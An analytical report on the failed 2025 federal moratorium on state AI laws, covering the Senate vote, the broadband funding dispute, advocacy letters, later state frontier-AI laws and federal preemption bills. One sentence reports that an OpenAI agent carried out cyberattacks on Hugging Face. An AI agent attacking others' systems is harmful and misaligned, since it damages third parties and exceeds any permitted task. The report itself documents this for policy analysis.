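Obernolte's most distinctive argument was that if states built up their own AI laws, they would resist a federal one. He blamed state legislatures for the failure of a federal privacy bill the year before, saying that they felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks".

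Past cases mostly suggest that state rules encourage Congress to act. In the early 1960s California set the first American limits on car emissions. Carmakers argued that California was a special case, but they asked for national standards once New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules while allowing California to seek a waiver. Food manufacturers likewise lobbied for federal labelling rules in the late 1980s, once many states were considering their own. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress is most likely to act when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one. A ten-year moratorium would have removed that fear. They also find that the opportunity for federal legislation shrinks once state rules are deeply entrenched, which gives Obernolte's argument some support.

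Obernolte said at the hearing that he wanted the pause to last "months, not years". Williams and Winters noted that he had nonetheless supported a text that set it at ten years.

### What the states did next

After the Senate removed the clause, three states enacted safety laws for developers of the most advanced AI models (frontier models). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. California and New York both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, making it the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

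Supporters were therefore right that state laws would multiply and differ. The Chamber's prediction about national products also looks plausible, since the simplest course for a developer is probably to apply the shortest deadline everywhere. But the differences are small so far. Frazier and Thierer had feared several competing audit regimes, but only one exists. New York's law covers only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does not directly burden start-ups. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed and that the more modest ones, which resembled what companies already did, had passed.

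Supporters of the moratorium cited Colorado most often. Governor Polis called a special session in August 2025 to amend the state's AI Act, but legislators could not agree on revisions and postponed the act to 30 June 2026 instead. Virginia's governor had already vetoed a similar bill, and Texas had cut its own version down to a much lighter law. States seem to have been more cautious than supporters of the moratorium predicted, though repeated federal threats to override their laws may account for some of that caution.

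It is still unclear whether the laws proved expensive. The supporters' figures were projections, surveys or estimates for other kinds of law, and no one in the debate has cited a measured cost of complying with a state AI law. California's frontier law has been in force for less than a year, and the other two have not taken effect. Even good data on these three laws would mostly cover very large companies, with little on the small lenders and employers that the Chamber's coalition said it was worried about.

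### What Washington did next

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, to try to restrain the states without Congress. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some of their money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a federal fund of about $42 billion. An executive order cannot suspend a state law by itself, so this one relied on lawsuits and financial pressure. It also asked Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for some, including those on child safety.

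Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who at the May 2025 hearing had accused Republicans of offering tech companies "blanket immunity". On 4 June 2026 they published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. In July the two introduced a revised and shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act.

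| | House moratorium, May 2025 | Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Most laws written specifically for AI | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | A narrower group, mainly on catastrophic risk |
| Duration | Ten years | Three years | No end date |
| Federal rules in their place | None | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Safety plans, audits and incident reports |

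Both later bills would have supplied the federal rules that the moratorium lacked. The June draft left in place state laws on how companies use AI, which would include most rules on hiring and lending. It would still have displaced a California law on disclosing training data. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that it could also have displaced the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws.

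Part of the coalition remained opposed. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to reject preemption. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group called the act an improvement but objected that state laws would lapse immediately, while the private auditors meant to check the companies would take years to establish. Another advocacy group, Public Knowledge, opposed the draft and then endorsed the revised bill, according to Capitol Releases.

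The bill then stalled. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 16 September, ten members of both parties, including Obernolte and Trahan, urged House leaders to act after an OpenAI agent carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that this made strong federal legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

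State laws gave Obernolte rules to build on, although seventeen months without a federal law might seem to support his prediction. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the June draft would turn the leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards. The most visible resistance came from advocacy groups, which objected mainly to preemption. State laws were not the only reason for the draft. Trahan attributed her support to the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, which would presumably have alarmed Congress under a moratorium too. A moratorium might have made a federal law easier to negotiate, because there would have been fewer state laws to displace, but companies already free of state rules would have had less reason to accept one.

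## From the House to the 99–1 Senate vote

The House passed the moratorium three days after the letter, but the Byrd rule made it unlikely to survive the Senate in that form. Cruz, whose Commerce Committee handled that part of the bill, sought to give the ban a budgetary effect by rewriting it as a condition on a grant. His text of 5 June added $500 million to BEAD, the federal broadband fund, and denied that money to states that regulated AI, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce reconciliation ties AI ban to broadband funds* (2025).

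On Cruz's account, this made the moratorium much weaker. The House version would have bound every state, while the Senate version was "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states", according to a statement from his committee quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*. A state could keep its AI laws by declining the new money. Split evenly among the states, $500 million comes to $10 million each. California would hardly have given up its AI laws for that, so much of the patchwork that supporters complained about would have survived. The clause could restrain many states only if they stood to lose more than the new money, and opponents argued that they did.

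### The dispute over the broadband fund

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the condition covered the whole $42.45 billion fund. The Commerce Department had already committed the money to the states, but the states had not yet committed any of it to the companies that would build the networks. Her *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* pointed out that the draft restricted spending under "this section", which meant the entire BEAD statute. A state would therefore have had to certify that it was not enforcing AI laws before passing on money it had already won. The draft also let the department take back a state's grant and reissue it with the AI condition.

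Cantwell gave the example of Utah, which had a $317 million grant and a law requiring businesses to disclose their use of generative AI. On her reading, Utah would have had to stop enforcing that law or have the grant frozen, even if it never applied for the new money.

Elizabeth MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, advises on whether provisions comply with the Byrd rule. She cleared Cruz's text on the weekend of 21 June, then reopened her review. Senators told Axios that by 26 June she wanted a rewrite. Shortly before that news broke, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had published an analysis similar to Cantwell's. On 27 June MacDonough approved the clause. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) quotes a Senate Democrats' release saying that her approval held "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million". Cruz declared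 the issue settled.

The risk to existing BEAD money was only partly settled. The Commerce Department could still have taken back a state's original grant if the state accepted new money and then broke the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*. On 30 June, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) still listed the effect on existing BEAD money as unresolved. Cantwell's claim that the clause would apply to every state no longer looked right, but accepting the new money had become a bad deal. If the new fund had been divided like the old one, Utah would have risked $317 million to gain less than $4 million.

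### The other letters

Others objected to the clause both before and after Demand Progress's coalition did. When the House committee debated it in May, Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, read out letters from Encode AI, Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and Issue One, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*. On the day of the coalition's letter, *House Urged To Ax Proposed 10-Year Ban On State AI Laws* (Grande, 2025) described the coalition as "the latest" to oppose the clause, after a group of state attorneys general.

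| Date in 2025 | Who wrote | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Week before 19 May | State attorneys general of both parties | 40 |
| 19 May | Demand Progress and its co-signatories | 141 organizations |
| 21 May | Coalition led by Common Sense Media, Encode AI, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance | 77 organizations |
| 3 June | State legislators from all 50 states | 260 |
| 12 June | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and allies | More than 50 organizations |
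| 27 June | Republican governors | 17 |
| 30 June | Common Sense Media's coalition, enlarged | More than 130 organizations |

Some organizations appear in more than one row, so adding up the rows would exaggerate the opposition. Common Sense Media (2025) signed Demand Progress's letter and led a separate one two days later, as did Encode AI and the Young People's Alliance. Public Citizen signed the May letter and the civil rights letter of 12 June. Demand Progress signed the letter of 30 June.

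The later letters also added arguments. The civil rights groups cited laws in Colorado, Washington and Virginia that require independent testing or accuracy standards for facial recognition, and warned that without such laws, untested systems could lead to false arrests. They called the broadband condition "a false choice", according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025).

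The state officials' letters had many Republican signatories, which Demand Progress's coalition largely lacked. *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, by MacKenzie for Americans for Responsible Innovation, reported that the 260 legislators included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. The governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote that they supported Trump's bill but could not support a provision that took away their power to protect their citizens. The signatories listed in the Arkansas Governor's Office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress* include Bill Lee of Tennessee, Blackburn's home state.

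### Blackburn's deal and the vote

Four Republican senators had been especially outspoken against the clause, according to The Texas Tribune (2025): Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. An amendment to strike it needed a simple majority. Democrats held 47 seats, so even if they all voted for the amendment, it needed four Republicans to pass. With only three, the vote would have tied and the amendment would have failed, so the clause's supporters had good reason to try to win Blackburn over.

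She and Cruz reached a deal on Sunday 29 June. It cut the moratorium to five years and kept the link to broadband money. States could still enforce general laws, including those on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's voice or likeness. But those laws could address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden", according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Cruz intended the exception to cover Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

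Opponents criticized the burden test the next day. Common Sense Media's coalition argued that many of these laws respond to problems that AI created, so they "burden AI systems by design". Americans for Responsible Innovation said that even the ELVIS Act would fail the test. Both statements appear in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, compiled by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that lawsuits over the test might produce a new patchwork. Chilson disagreed, telling Reason that the longer list of general laws made the laws Blackburn cared about safer.

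Chilson had a point. A burden is not "undue" merely because it falls on AI, and a judge could well have found a ban on cloning a singer's voice proportionate. But Tennessee would have had to win that argument in court, a risk it could avoid if the Senate dropped the clause.

Blackburn withdrew from the deal late on Monday night, less than 24 hours after making it. She said in a statement that the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole clause. The two had already held an online discussion of the issue on 18 June with the attorneys general of their states.

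The vote came during an all-night session on amendments. Cruz spoke at 4:04 a.m. on 1 July and urged senators to remove his own clause. At 4:24 a.m. the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) reported that the amendment also cancelled the $500 million. The Senate passed the rest of the bill at midday, with the vice president breaking a 50–50 tie. The House accepted the Senate's version, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

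### Explanations of the defeat

The 99–1 result greatly exaggerates how many senators opposed the moratorium. Chilson called the vote a procedural effort by Republican leaders to reunite their senators before the vote on the whole bill. He said they had wanted a 100–0 result, partly so that nobody would mistake the tally for the real count, and described the outcome as "a really close win" for opponents. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, Mowshowitz (2025) quotes and accepts this account, although he opposed the moratorium.

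Chilson had an obvious reason to play down his side's defeat, but Cruz's vote against his own clause fits Chilson's account. So does a remark by Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, that the moratorium had looked as if it might survive "just hours earlier". AP's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* (2025) quotes Steyer and Cruz's claim that the deal could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it.

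Even Tillis's vote may have had little to do with AI. Mowshowitz says Tillis was opposing every amendment on principle. That explanation does not quite match the press gallery's log, which records all Republicans voting earlier that night to waive budget rules for an amendment about teachers.

Accounts differ on what turned senators against the clause. Axios credits "a flood of opposition" from governors, state legislators, attorneys general, conservative commentators, religious groups, unions and more than 100 consumer and children's groups. AP gives most of the credit to conservatives. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's podcast, denounced the clause as "AI amnesty" and urged viewers to call their senators. Davis also says he texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Thierer, who had first proposed the moratorium, told AP that Republican hostility to Big Tech was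 "the differentiating factor".

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and worries chiefly about catastrophic risks, goes further, saying that all the important opposition was Republican. The vote count mostly supports him and AP. Nearly every Democrat was ready to strike the clause anyway, so the result depended on a few Republicans. But those Republicans needed the Democrats' 47 votes. Cantwell and a liberal think tank also did much to publicize the threat to broadband grants, which was one of the Republicans' own objections, according to Axios's *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). The flood and the conservative revolt overlapped, since Axios's list includes Republican officials and commentators.

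Mowshowitz also observes that opponents hardly mentioned catastrophic risk. There were exceptions, such as the Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit that prepared advertisements reminding conservative audiences of warnings by politicians, including Cruz, about superhuman AI "going rogue". Amodei had also written that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years. But Blackburn talked about children, artists and Congress's failure to act, and Paul objected to federal overreach.

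Cruz blamed "outside interests". In his floor speech, he named, among others, China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". AP noted that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had opposed him. Those officials are a more plausible influence on Republican senators than anyone on Cruz's list.

### What the letter contributed

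CNN covered the letter, as did Grande's report in Law360, PYMNTS's *Coalition Asks US House to Reject Freeze on State AI Regulations*, and Common Dreams' *140+ Groups Oppose House GOP's Sweeping Ban on State AI Regulation*.

The letter was also useful to Senate Democrats who already opposed the moratorium. They published two lists of ten statements against it, and half of the twenty came from the coalition. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes five of the signatories. *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes four others and the letter itself, under the name "Civil Society (140 organizations)". The Democrats chose the letter's passage on cars and public trust and placed it eighth, well below the statements from governors and attorneys general.

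There is much less evidence that the letter changed a Republican's mind. Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, credits 37 attorneys general and 17 governors with speaking out, and mentions no advocacy group. (She may have left out the attorneys general of territories and the District of Columbia, which would explain why she counted fewer than 40.) This omission is only weak evidence against the letter's influence, since a senator addressing conservatives had little to gain by crediting a group like Greenpeace. Cruz's complaint about a teachers' union leader could refer to the American Federation of Teachers, which signed the letter. But the union also opposed the moratorium in other ways, and Cruz had political reasons to present his opponents as left-wing.

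The letter came early enough that it could have influenced the House's exemption for criminal penalties, which followed talks with unnamed consumer groups. However, the signatories had asked the House to drop the clause, not to add exceptions. Other possible causes are the earlier letter from the 40 attorneys general, the children's and consumer groups' objections that Castor read aloud at the committee's debate, and the committee's own worry about child sexual abuse material.

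The letter of 30 June is more likely to have influenced the outcome. Its signatories argued that Blackburn's deal would fail to protect children and artists, and she withdrew that night for much the same reason. Axios also reports that groups seized on the loophole before she backed out. But the letter's influence is only inferred from timing, and Blackburn was also hearing from Bannon's allies and Republican officials. The 19 May letter would deserve little credit for the June one, because Demand Progress was one of more than 130 signatories and Common Sense Media's coalition already existed by 21 May. Other groups also claim some influence, including Issue One, a political reform group that says it mobilized more than 60,000 people against the moratorium.

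### Demand Progress's later letters

Republicans tried again in November 2025 to ban state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. On 19 November, Demand Progress and more than 250 organizations asked Congress to keep the ban out of the bill. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA among the signatories. The letter repeated the May letter's warning about rents, civil rights and biological weapons almost word for word. A week later, 36 state attorneys general made a similar request, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025).

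Congress passed the defence bill in December without the ban, and Trump turned to his executive order instead. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reported that he had publicly asked Congress for the ban. In June he had stayed publicly neutral, though Cruz said Trump had privately called the deal with Blackburn "a terrific agreement". The failure in December suggests that Trump's open support might not have saved the moratorium in July either. The comparison is imperfect because the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could block it without Republican help.

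In June 2026 Demand Progress organized another letter, from more than 130 groups, against the three-year limit that Obernolte and Trahan's draft would place on state laws. The signatories argued that the feared patchwork "has not materialized" and that the few regulatory laws states had passed were "intentionally harmonized", according to *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. The claim about harmonization is too strong, since California and New York set different deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

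The narrower FRONTIER Act replaced the draft in July and then stalled. It met part of the coalition's objection, but it is unclear whether the letter contributed to the change.
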